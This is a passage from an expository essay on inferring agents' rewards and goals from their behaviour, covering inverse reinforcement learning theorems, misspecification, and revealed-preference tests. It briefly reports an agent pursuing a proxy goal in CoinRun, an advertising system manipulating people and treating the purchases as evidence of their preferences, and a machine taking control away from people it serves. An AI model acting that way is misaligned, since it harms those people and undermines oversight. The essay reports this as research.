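Skalse and Abate also cover a third behavioural model, maximum causal entropy, which is related to the route model of Ziebart and colleagues. An agent of this kind maximises its discounted rewards plus a bonus for keeping its choices at each step as random as possible. It tends to avoid plans that fail after one slip, as a traveller might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections to miss. Their theorems for the three models come to this:

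| Change to the reward | Optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same behaviour | Different, if the degree of randomness is fixed |
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| S′-redistribution | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | Same behaviour | Different |

The lists are complete, so for the two noisy models, any two rewards that produce the same policy differ only by some combination of potential shaping and redistribution. In the town with ten places, these two kinds of change account for exactly the 370 numbers that the walker's policy does not determine.

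Much of this freedom is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational agent therefore ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, in the environment where the observer watched the agent. An engineer who wants to improve on the agent's performance in that environment can use any of them. If the agent is optimal instead, the rewards that fit its behaviour are guaranteed to agree only on which policies are best. Except in a few special cases, they may rank the other policies differently.

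Even when an agent behaves optimally, we can only infer that an action it never takes is worse if we know that it takes every optimal action some of the time. A walker who always goes to the park might be breaking a tie, in which case the street is just as good. This is why a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy in Ng and Russell's analysis. If we assume that she sometimes uses each of her equally good options, a walker with a reward of zero would sometimes be on the street, so a year of only park walks rules that reward out. This conclusion depends on the assumption about ties, which the observer has to justify with something other than her walks.

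### A reward in a new place

The guarantee about rankings stops at the edge of the environment. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap round. On the slippery version of the grid, an agent that tries to go right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and it slips in the same way when it tries the other directions. On the dry version it lands where it aimed. Here are two rewards of the kind they describe, which depend only on where the agent lands:

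| Where the agent lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under Reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under Reward B. The averages for the other directions also match, so an agent behaves identically under both rewards. On the dry grid, it would go right under Reward A and left under Reward B.

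Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment can cause a large error. Even if the transition probabilities differ in only one state, there are always pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly but come as close as you like to ranking policies in opposite orders in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes.

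A small change in discounting can do this in the café example. With a potential of 50 instead of 5, the two steps have rewards of 45 and −49, and the café route is still worth 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.91, it is worth 45 − 0.91 × 49 = 0.41, less than the 0.5 for the direct street. An agent with these rewards would now go direct, although under the original reward the café route is worth 0.91 and is still better.

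These are worst cases. Rewards of 45 and −49 for a walk to work look contrived, and an observer may have good reasons to exclude them. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is known to apply to a single transition, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, and their result about the discount factor no longer applies. Using only two weights, for minutes and parks, was such a restriction, which is why so little data was enough to infer so much. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, which the observed behaviour often can't confirm.

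### Watching in several environments

Observing the same agent in different circumstances gives better evidence. Amin and Singh addressed the ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh observe that most earlier work inferred rewards from one fixed environment, and they propose using several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. They point out that the reward remains unidentifiable in a single environment even in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a machine act together and the person can try to clear up the machine's uncertainty about the reward.

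Letting the walker stop at the café provides a useful second environment. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational walker has reached the café and may stop there for a reward of 0. She goes on to the office 73% of the time under the original reward, but less than 2% of the time under the shaped reward. A few weeks of watching her at the café door would therefore settle which reward is right, even though a lifetime of watching her choose between the two routes at home would not.

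This test assumes that stopping has no reward of its own. If the observer allows that she may dislike stopping, and gives it a reward of −5, the shaped reward also predicts 73%. New environments add new unknowns, and they reduce the ambiguity only if something stays the same between them.

In their result on combining environments, Cao and colleagues keep the reward the same and limit what it can depend on. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, they assume a maximum-causal-entropy agent whose reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. Disguising such a reward by potential shaping requires using the average potential of the states an action might lead to. That average changes with the transition probabilities, so a disguise that fits one environment generally fails in another. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the shaping term uses the potential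 of the state actually reached, and by the 1999 theorem an observer watching an optimal agent cannot detect the shaping by changing the transition probabilities. The observer would have to change the discounting or, as at the café, cut the process short.

### The coin and the end of the level

This ambiguity also arises by accident, as it did with the CoinRun agent. Every training level had the coin at its far end, and when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent ran past it. An observer with every recording from training and a perfect theory of how the agent chose its actions would still have had no evidence for "get the coin" over "go right".

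The researchers created the second environment by moving the coin after the agent was trained. This is an environment intervention, a change to one feature of the situation that separates two hypotheses about a motive. It reveals what that agent pursues. In another experiment, they moved some of the coins during training, which produces a different agent that may pursue something else.

Partial identifiability does not explain why the agent learnt to go right instead of fetching the coin, which would have scored equally well. To explain that, we would need to know which of the two behaviours the training process tends to produce first.

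### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do, because he does not know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) isolate this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* by assuming that the observer can measure the AI's utility (the score it tries to maximise) and has seen the results of every decision in the training environment. They then ask what the AI would do in a new environment.

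They represent the AI's beliefs by a world model, a set of causal mechanisms that determine how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. They claim only that such a model accounts for the AI's behaviour, not that one literally exists inside it. Their main assumption, which they call grounding, is that for every decision the world model gives the same probabilities as the training environment. This is plausible for a system that is well practised in that environment. But an agent can be right about how often each result occurs and still be wrong about what causes it.

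In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can see which type a patient belongs to. They can see a blood-pressure indicator, $Z$, and whether the treatment worked. Now the AI has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which sets $Z$ to 1 for everybody. Bellot and colleagues give two world models, here called M and N, that agree completely about training:

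| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Treatments 0 and 1 in training | With $Z$ set to 1, model M | With $Z$ set to 1, model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
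| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

An AI with model M would give treatment 1 to patients on the second drug, and an AI with model N would give treatment 0. The two AIs behave the same way in training. The models differ only over types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood-pressure indicator was never 1 in training.

To find the full range of possibilities, we treat those three types as unknown. Types 1 and 4 already had $Z = 1$, so a grounded AI must be right about them. Treatment 1 works for both, or 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 works for one, or 20%. The other 60% could go either way. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of them and treatment 0 works for all of them, so treatment 1 succeeds for 40% of patients and treatment 0 for 80%. In the worst case for treatment 0, it fails for all of them and treatment 1 works for all of them, so treatment 0 succeeds for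 20% and treatment 1 for 100%. As far as the observer can tell, the AI may believe that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.4, or that treatment 0 is worse by as much as 0.8. Bellot and colleagues report these bounds as −0.4 and −0.8. Because both are negative, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The same reasoning gives their general condition. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient when it decides, the observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when some alternative $d$ satisfies

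$$P_d(Y=1, z) - \big[P_{d^*}(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\big] > 0$$

Here $Y = 1$ means the treatment worked, $z$ is the value the intervention imposes, and the probabilities come from training. The first term is the least $d$ could achieve in the new environment, and the bracket is the most $d^*$ could achieve. If the condition fails for every alternative, there are two world models that fit all the training data, one in which $d^*$ is the worse choice and one in which it is not.

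The condition is hard to meet because, if the treatment does not affect $Z$, the left side can be positive only when more than half of the training patients had $Z = 1$. In the example only 40% did, so no pattern of successes and failures could have made the AI predictable. Suppose instead that 90% had $Z = 1$, and that 80% of all patients given treatment 1 had $Z = 1$ and were treated successfully, compared with 30% of all patients given treatment 0. The left side is then 0.8 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4, so the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0.

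Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens to the bounds when the observer knows less:

| What the observer assumes | Lower bound on the advantage of treatment 1 | Lower bound on the advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the second drug sets $Z$ to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
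| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of the new patients have $Z = 1$, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about $Z$ has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

Utilities here run from 0 to 1, so a bound of −1 means that the training behaviour has contributed nothing. The row about a proxy is the closest to CoinRun, because there the AI has learnt a proxy for the measured utility. If the observer can assume nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured utility, those bounds also fall to −1. Evidence from several environments helps, as it does for rewards, by tightening the bounds.

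These limits allow for every world model that fits the behaviour, however strange, so a real AI may be more predictable than they suggest. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if we know the causal structure, for instance that no hidden factor links blood pressure to recovery once a third variable is known. That knowledge has to come from outside the behavioural record.

Some beliefs leave no trace in behaviour. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if its expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. Suppose a treatment works for 70% of patients in one group. A grounded AI might believe that the success rate among those same patients, had they belonged to the other group, would have been anything from 0 to 100%, so the difference it perceives lies between −0.7 and 0.3. Zero is always within the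 range, so the AI's behaviour can never show that it believes its decision is unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, so the behaviour cannot show that the AI believes its decision is nearly fair either.

The observer can infer more about the AI's beliefs about harm. In the medical example, treatment 1 harms a patient if treatment 0 would have worked and treatment 1 does not. Treatment 0 worked for 40% of patients in training, so a grounded AI cannot believe that treatment 1 harms more than 40% of them. The observer can set this limit because he has seen the results of both treatments, whereas nobody has seen what happens to patients when only their group changes.

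## What can be inferred from an agent that makes mistakes?

Suppose the walker takes the park to work every morning and the street home every evening. She may like the park only in the morning, or she may like it at both times but take whichever route is nearest to the office door when she is tired. The first explanation attributes the difference to what she wants, and the second to how she chooses. The theorems about ambiguity assume that the observer knows how she chooses. If he doesn't, he has to infer both what she wants and how she chooses from the same walks.

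### A planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so he can predict everything the agent will do and has nothing more to learn by watching.

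Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

New environments, which helped to separate one reward from another when the agent chose well, may not help here. A planner can include any pattern of error, including a different one for each environment. A Bayesian observer has the same difficulty. To work out how probable the walks are under a given reward, he has to average over the planners she might have:

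$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

He cannot do this without a prior over planners, $P(p)$.

### Why the simplest explanation can be useless

When several explanations fit equally well, people often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because some of the simplest pairs are worthless as explanations. They construct three of these, which they call degenerate.

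The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which returns $\pi$ for any reward. The second uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, $R_\pi$, gives 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else. The third combines the reward $-R_\pi$ with an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

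The walker's two decisions are enough to check them. Each cell gives the reward for the park, then for the street:

| Planner | Morning | Evening | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses well in the morning, takes the nearest road in the evening | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Likes the park, but is careless when tired |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Wants nothing |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Wants exactly what she does |
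| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Wants the opposite of what she does, and always fails |
| Chooses badly in the morning, takes the nearest road in the evening | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Dislikes the park, and is perverse in the morning |

All five pairs lead to choosing the park in the morning and the street in the evening. The greedy planner, for example, compares 1 with 0 in the morning and takes the park, then compares 0 with 1 in the evening and takes the street.

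Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any compatible planner-reward pair into a program for the policy. Adding another short instruction, such as "return this policy whatever the reward", turns that into a program for a degenerate pair. If each instruction takes 100 bits, the shortest program for a degenerate pair is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair, which is a negligible difference for a policy that covers everything a person might do.

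A pair that matches our ordinary judgements about someone is probably much longer, because it has to include how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant information shifts people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to specify the strength of this effect for each kind of product, since it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can't infer such details from the policy alone, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

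This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. If it is right, a simplicity prior strongly favours the degenerate pairs. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit, so a reasonable pair 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one starts at odds of $2^{1000}$ to 1 against. Observing more behaviour cannot shift these odds, because both pairs predict it perfectly. If the conjecture is wrong, and the reasonable pair is about as short as the degenerate ones, the prior still only gives them about equal probability.

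The last row of the table does not depend on the conjecture. For any planner $p$, we can define a planner $-p$ that reverses the sign of the reward it is given and then does what $p$ would do with the result. If we give $-p$ the reward $-R$, the two minus signs cancel and it behaves exactly as $p$ does with $R$. Two minus signs add very little to a program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

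### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a robot has to act for someone whose reward it cannot infer. Its regret is the difference between the best return it could have achieved under that person's true reward and the return it actually achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result from Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

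We can see why by comparing a reward with its opposite. Let $V_R^\pi$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. Reversing the reward turns the worst policy into the best one, so

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

The right-hand side is the largest possible regret under $R$. The two regrets on the left add up to it, so at least one of them must be half of it or more. Choosing the $R$ that maximises the right-hand side gives the result.

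If the robot chooses the walker's route, and one route has a reward of 1 and the other −1, always choosing the park gives a regret of 0 or 2, depending on which route she prefers. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever she prefers, which is half the maximum.

This is a worst case over all rewards, so it does not mean that a robot will usually do this badly. If the robot had good reason to think that most people who walk through parks like them, it could do much better on average, but that reason would have to come from something other than the walks.

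### Ways to resist the argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the program "0" stands for the true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, a language that made the true pair short would have to be designed to favour it, and its designer would need to know what people want.

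Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute does not rule out the indifferent planner, which is quick because it never uses the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but someone can build new ones by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in others.

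If the observer asks the walker what she wants, her answer is also behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce that answer. To learn her preferences from it, the observer has to assume that she knows them and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

The argument is weaker if the observer can see more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has three kings and two tens and will lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could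 read her algorithm, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But this works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent. We might learn this from the variable names in a computer program, but the parts of Alice's brain have no labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot deduce these from observation alone. People often agree in their judgements of one another's preferences and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would let an observer infer the rest.

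The choice of assumption matters most when a machine can change the behaviour it learns from. Suppose an advertising system manipulates people into buying a product, then treats the purchases as evidence that they like it. They may be rational and now want the product, or their wants may be unchanged and the advertisements may have overridden their planning. The second explanation implies high regret, which Armstrong and Mindermann propose using to detect manipulation. But they also note that if people are not fully rational, a machine that maximises their true reward can gain by taking control away from them.

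### Errors of a known kind

Most researchers start with an assumption about the planner, either that the agent is close to rational or that its errors follow a pattern psychologists have already described. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used Bayesian inference to identify specific biases and the agent's preferences at the same time, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. One of these biases was hyperbolic discounting, which strongly favours immediate rewards by valuing a reward of $r$ after a delay of $t$ at $r/(1+kt)$.

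Suppose the walker always chooses cake when she orders at the café counter, but salad when she orders four hours ahead. She enjoys the cake as soon as she gets it, while the benefit of the salad comes two hours later. Under the exponential discounting we have used so far, she should never switch, because ordering ahead delays both rewards by four hours and so multiplies their values by the same factor. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent would have to treat some of her choices as random slips, although she makes them every time. If most of his data came from the counter, he would conclude that she prefers cake.

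With hyperbolic discounting, the switch is informative. Let the cake be worth $c$ and the salad $s$, and let $k$ be 1 per hour. Her choice at the counter means that $c > s/3$, and her choice in advance means that $c/5 < s/7$. Together they imply that the salad is worth between 1.4 and 3 times as much to her as the cake. If the observer does not know $k$, the limits become

$$\frac{1+6k}{1+4k} < \frac{s}{c} < 1+2k$$

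The lower limit is above 1 for every positive $k$, so he can conclude that she values the salad more even though he doesn't know how strong her bias is. But he has assumed that her impatience is a mistake. Someone else could say that she really wants cake whenever she is at the counter, and her orders could not settle the disagreement.

Researchers can also try to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tested methods that learn the planner and the reward in two separate steps, and concluded that these methods face significant practical difficulties. Learning them separately avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, in which the observer infers both at once from the same behaviour. But the first step requires either some behaviour whose purpose the researchers already know or an assumption that can replace that knowledge.

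One can also assume that agents improve with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone learn to act well. In one version, the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero over time. In another, its behaviour approaches that of a Boltzmann-rational agent. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

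An observer who assumes that an agent improves with practice can rule out the opposite reward. Suppose a newcomer to the town tries both routes and gradually settles on the park route. If she hated the park, she would be getting worse with practice, which contradicts the assumption. The observer still can't rule out a reward of zero, under which she has no regret whatever she does.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

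An observer's behavioural model may be roughly right but wrong in detail, which is called misspecification. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which mismatches are harmless. The observer looks for a reward that would produce the observed policy if the model were correct. Skalse and Abate ask whether every reward that could be found this way leads to the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

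If the observer knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, the answers are:

| Observer's model | He finds the right best policies if | He ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the agent is optimal and sometimes takes each of its equally good actions | no guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | the agent sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | the agent is Boltzmann-rational, however erratic |
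| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | the agent maximises causal entropy, whatever weight it puts on randomness |

An observer who wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model is misled less than one who wrongly assumes either of the other two. Suppose the walker takes the better turning on 70% of days at each of two junctions, although a wrong turn adds ten minutes to her walk at the first and one minute at the second. A Boltzmann-rational agent would make the ten-minute mistake less often, so the model is wrong about her. The observer still learns which turning is better at each junction, but he infers that both mistakes are equally bad, so he cannot tell which junction a helper should deal with first.

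This guarantee no longer holds if her most common choice is a mistake. Someone who habitually does the worse thing, such as the walker at the cake counter, does not meet the condition in the table. The optimality model does not allow for any mistakes.

None of the three models corrects for an observer's mistake about the transition probabilities. Suppose that a footbridge saves a walker five minutes when it is dry, but on one day in five it floods and delays her by 30 minutes. Using it would lose her two minutes on average, so she avoids it. If the observer thinks it floods on only one day in ten, he calculates that she would gain 1.5 minutes on average and concludes that she must dislike the bridge. A robot that acted on this conclusion would avoid the bridge even in a dry summer, when she would be glad to use it.

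Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that there is no guarantee that a very small mistake about the environment will do little harm. In their 2022 paper, they had presumed that it would do little harm, but left the question open. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing every difference that potential shaping or redistribution could account for and scaling what was left to a standard size. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

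They proved that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, and the agent's actions affect where it goes, he cannot be sure of getting within 0.5 of the true reward, a distance they describe as very large. The same is true if he is wrong about the transition probabilities.

In the café example, changing the discount factor could reverse the choice of route, and so can an observer's mistake about the factor. If he thinks the factor is 0.91 when it is really 0.9, he could infer a reward of −45.5 for reaching the café and 51 for going on to the office. He would then calculate that the café route is worth 0.91, which fits the walker's choice. At her real discount factor, that route would be worth only 0.4, while the direct street is worth 0.5, so a robot that used the inferred reward and the correct factor would send her down the direct street.

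This matters because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. But as before, the bad examples involve large rewards that almost cancel out, so a small mistake may do little damage if the observer has good reason to rule out such cases.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. A Boltzmann-rational walker who values the park route at 0.01 more than the street chooses the park on 50.25% of days, while one who values it at 0.01 less chooses it on 49.75%. The two walkers have opposite preferences, but an observer with a limited sample could easily confuse them. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models.

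Their measure may exaggerate the harm in this case. It ignores the size of the rewards, so it treats mistaking one nearly indifferent person for another as the worst possible error, even though neither would mind much which route a robot chose. But near-equal frequencies can also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically.

The theorems show what an observer cannot guarantee, but experiments are needed to find out how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate describe a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who simulated many of the biases that behavioural psychologists have proposed. The study confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that making the model more accurate can reduce them. Improving a model of human error can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody can make it perfect.

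### A test with known answers

With human subjects, researchers have no independent record of the true reward to check their inferences against. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by assigning motives to artificial agents and testing whether a classifier could recover them. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, played the agents as characters in a text-based dungeon.

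Each character had one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. It also had one of nine "belief systems", which are moral outlooks, not beliefs about facts. They come from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons and combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The characters moved around a ten-by-ten grid, where they could take or leave objects and help, obstruct or ignore the people they met. Starace and Soule kept 10,338 games, with about 1.2 million recorded steps. They trained neural networks on 70% of the games and used the rest for validation and testing.

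The networks identified the motivation in 98–100% of cases, but the best one identified the belief system in only 34.0%, compared with about 11% for guessing. The predictions captured 1.95 of the 2.00 bits needed to specify a motivation and 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to specify a belief system.

Starace and Soule attribute the gap to how directly each trait affects behaviour. A character who wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things, but one who helps a stranger may do it out of kindness, because a rule requires it, or to keep some balance between good and evil. The results partly fit this account. Accuracy averaged 43.0% for the three evil outlooks and 30.5% for the three good ones, and the network tended to label ambiguous characters as neutral in both respects.

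Starace and Soule increased the share of squares where characters faced a moral choice from 30% to 81%, and also gave the classifier questions that the characters had asked, but the accuracy of an older type of network rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. The newer type of network reached 34.0%, so the older one had missed some of the available information. Nobody knows how much more a better classifier could extract.

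The known answers are also imperfect, because Starace and Soule know which outlook they assigned but not how far it governed what the model did. They kept only games in which the character's actions scored at least 0.7 for consistency with its profile, but the scoring can be puzzling. In one example, a chaotic evil character is offered power over helpless prisoners and instead reports the abuse to the authorities, an action that scored 0.9. They suggest that Llama's safety training makes such behaviour common. If so, the attempt to recover "evil" from behaviour may have failed partly because the model was not behaving in an evil way.

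Starace and Soule then used the same trained networks on games played by other language models, without retraining them:

| Model playing the characters | Belief system identified | Motivation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 34.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |

The network labelled 99% of Llama 3.3-70B's games "lawful good". A separate judge found that this model played its characters as coherently and faithfully as the others. However, its questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model, Llama 3.1-8B. The networks had evidently learnt from Llama 3.1-8B's writing style as well as from what its characters pursue.

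The training labels served as a normative assumption here. They linked each behaviour to a motive, which removed the freedom to pair any motive with any planner. Those links were no longer reliable when another model turned the same motives into different behaviour. An observer who had only the new games, without the assigned profiles, could not have measured how often the networks were wrong.

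## When is an optimiser a better explanation than none?

Every method described so far assumes there is an objective to find. Starace and Soule's classifiers had to assign one of four motivations to every character, so they would have assigned one even to a character that moved at random.

An observer can always find an objective, because every policy maximises a reward for doing exactly what it does. A stone, for example, maximises a reward for lying still. Saying that a process optimises something is therefore true of every process and doesn't help predict what it will do next.

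Saying that a process optimises something is more informative when the objective is simpler than the behaviour, or when it rules some behaviour out. "She likes the park", as an explanation of someone's walks, does both. It is much shorter than a list of a year's walks, and if she took the street every day with both routes open, that would be evidence against it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging claims that a system optimises something by how well they help us predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents his view in terms of different stances an observer can take towards the same system. In the physical stance, the observer predicts the system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, the observer predicts its behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires.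 On this view, the intentional stance is justified to the extent that it improves the observer's predictions, whatever the system is made of.

Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws explain its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their example of a game-playing computer is the network that chooses moves in the go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

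Predictive gain has to be a gain over something, and researchers have built formal tests around different rivals.

### Purchases that no preference can explain

Economists can test whether a shopper is maximising anything without first guessing what it is. Suppose the walker spends £9 a week on apples and pears:

| | Price of apples | Price of pears | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
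|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 a kilo | £1 a kilo | 4 kg of apples, 1 kg of pears | £6 |
| Week 2 | £1 a kilo | £2 a kilo | 1 kg of apples, 4 kg of pears | £6 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and had £3 left for more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must value the first basket strictly above the second. Her choice in week 2 implies the opposite. No fixed utility function (a number for each basket, higher for the ones she likes better) can fit both choices.

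With more purchases, the contradiction can run through a chain. She might choose A when she could have afforded B, B when she could have afforded C, and C when A would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids every such cycle. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases could have come from a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no revealed preference cycle with a strict preference (as stated in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

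The word "increasing" matters because without it, any purchases would fit a shopper who valued all baskets equally, just as any walk fits a reward of zero.

Passing the test may still be only weak evidence of optimising. If prices stay the same and the walker has £18 to spend in week 2, she could not have afforded the second basket in week 1, so no two choices that spend all her money can contradict each other. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) make the general point in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that a test has no power when the budgets never cross. Household records can come close to this, because incomes tend to rise over the years while relative prices change little.

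Even the original prices make an easy test. A shopper with no preferences, who spends £9 a week on a random mixture of fruit, would pass eight times in nine if every point on the budget line were equally likely. She contradicts herself only if she buys more than 3 of a possible 4.5 kilos of apples in week 1 and more than 3 of a possible 4.5 kilos of pears in week 2. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine.

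Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed using random shoppers of this kind to measure how demanding a test is. Andreoni and colleagues applied his method to two experiments. In the first, people divided money between themselves and a partner. Random choices would have broken GARP 75% of the time, but only 9% of participants broke it. In the second, people traded the size of a prize against their chance of winning it. Random choices would have broken GARP 91% of the time, and 44% of participants broke it, so they were still far more consistent than chance.

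Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, combine the two figures using the economist Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of possible choices that would pass. The experiment on sharing money scores 91 − 25 = 66 percentage points, and the one on prizes scores 56 − 9 = 47. A shopper who passes the test with apples and pears scores only 11. Beatty and Crawford report that taking the second share into account can radically change one's view of how well economic theory performs. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, go further and reverse the burden of proof. They presume that a consumer chooses at random until the data show that she is at least approximately maximising something.

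A single inconsistency is enough to fail GARP, so economists often forgive small ones. Afriat's efficiency index measures roughly what share of her money a shopper doesn't waste through inconsistent choices. The walker's index is two thirds, because each week she spent £9 when a basket she had ranked above her purchase cost £6. Forgiving small inconsistencies also makes it easier for random choices to pass the test. If we ignore waste of up to 5% in the experiment on sharing money, the failure rate falls from 9% to 2% for the participants and from 75% to 59% for random choices.

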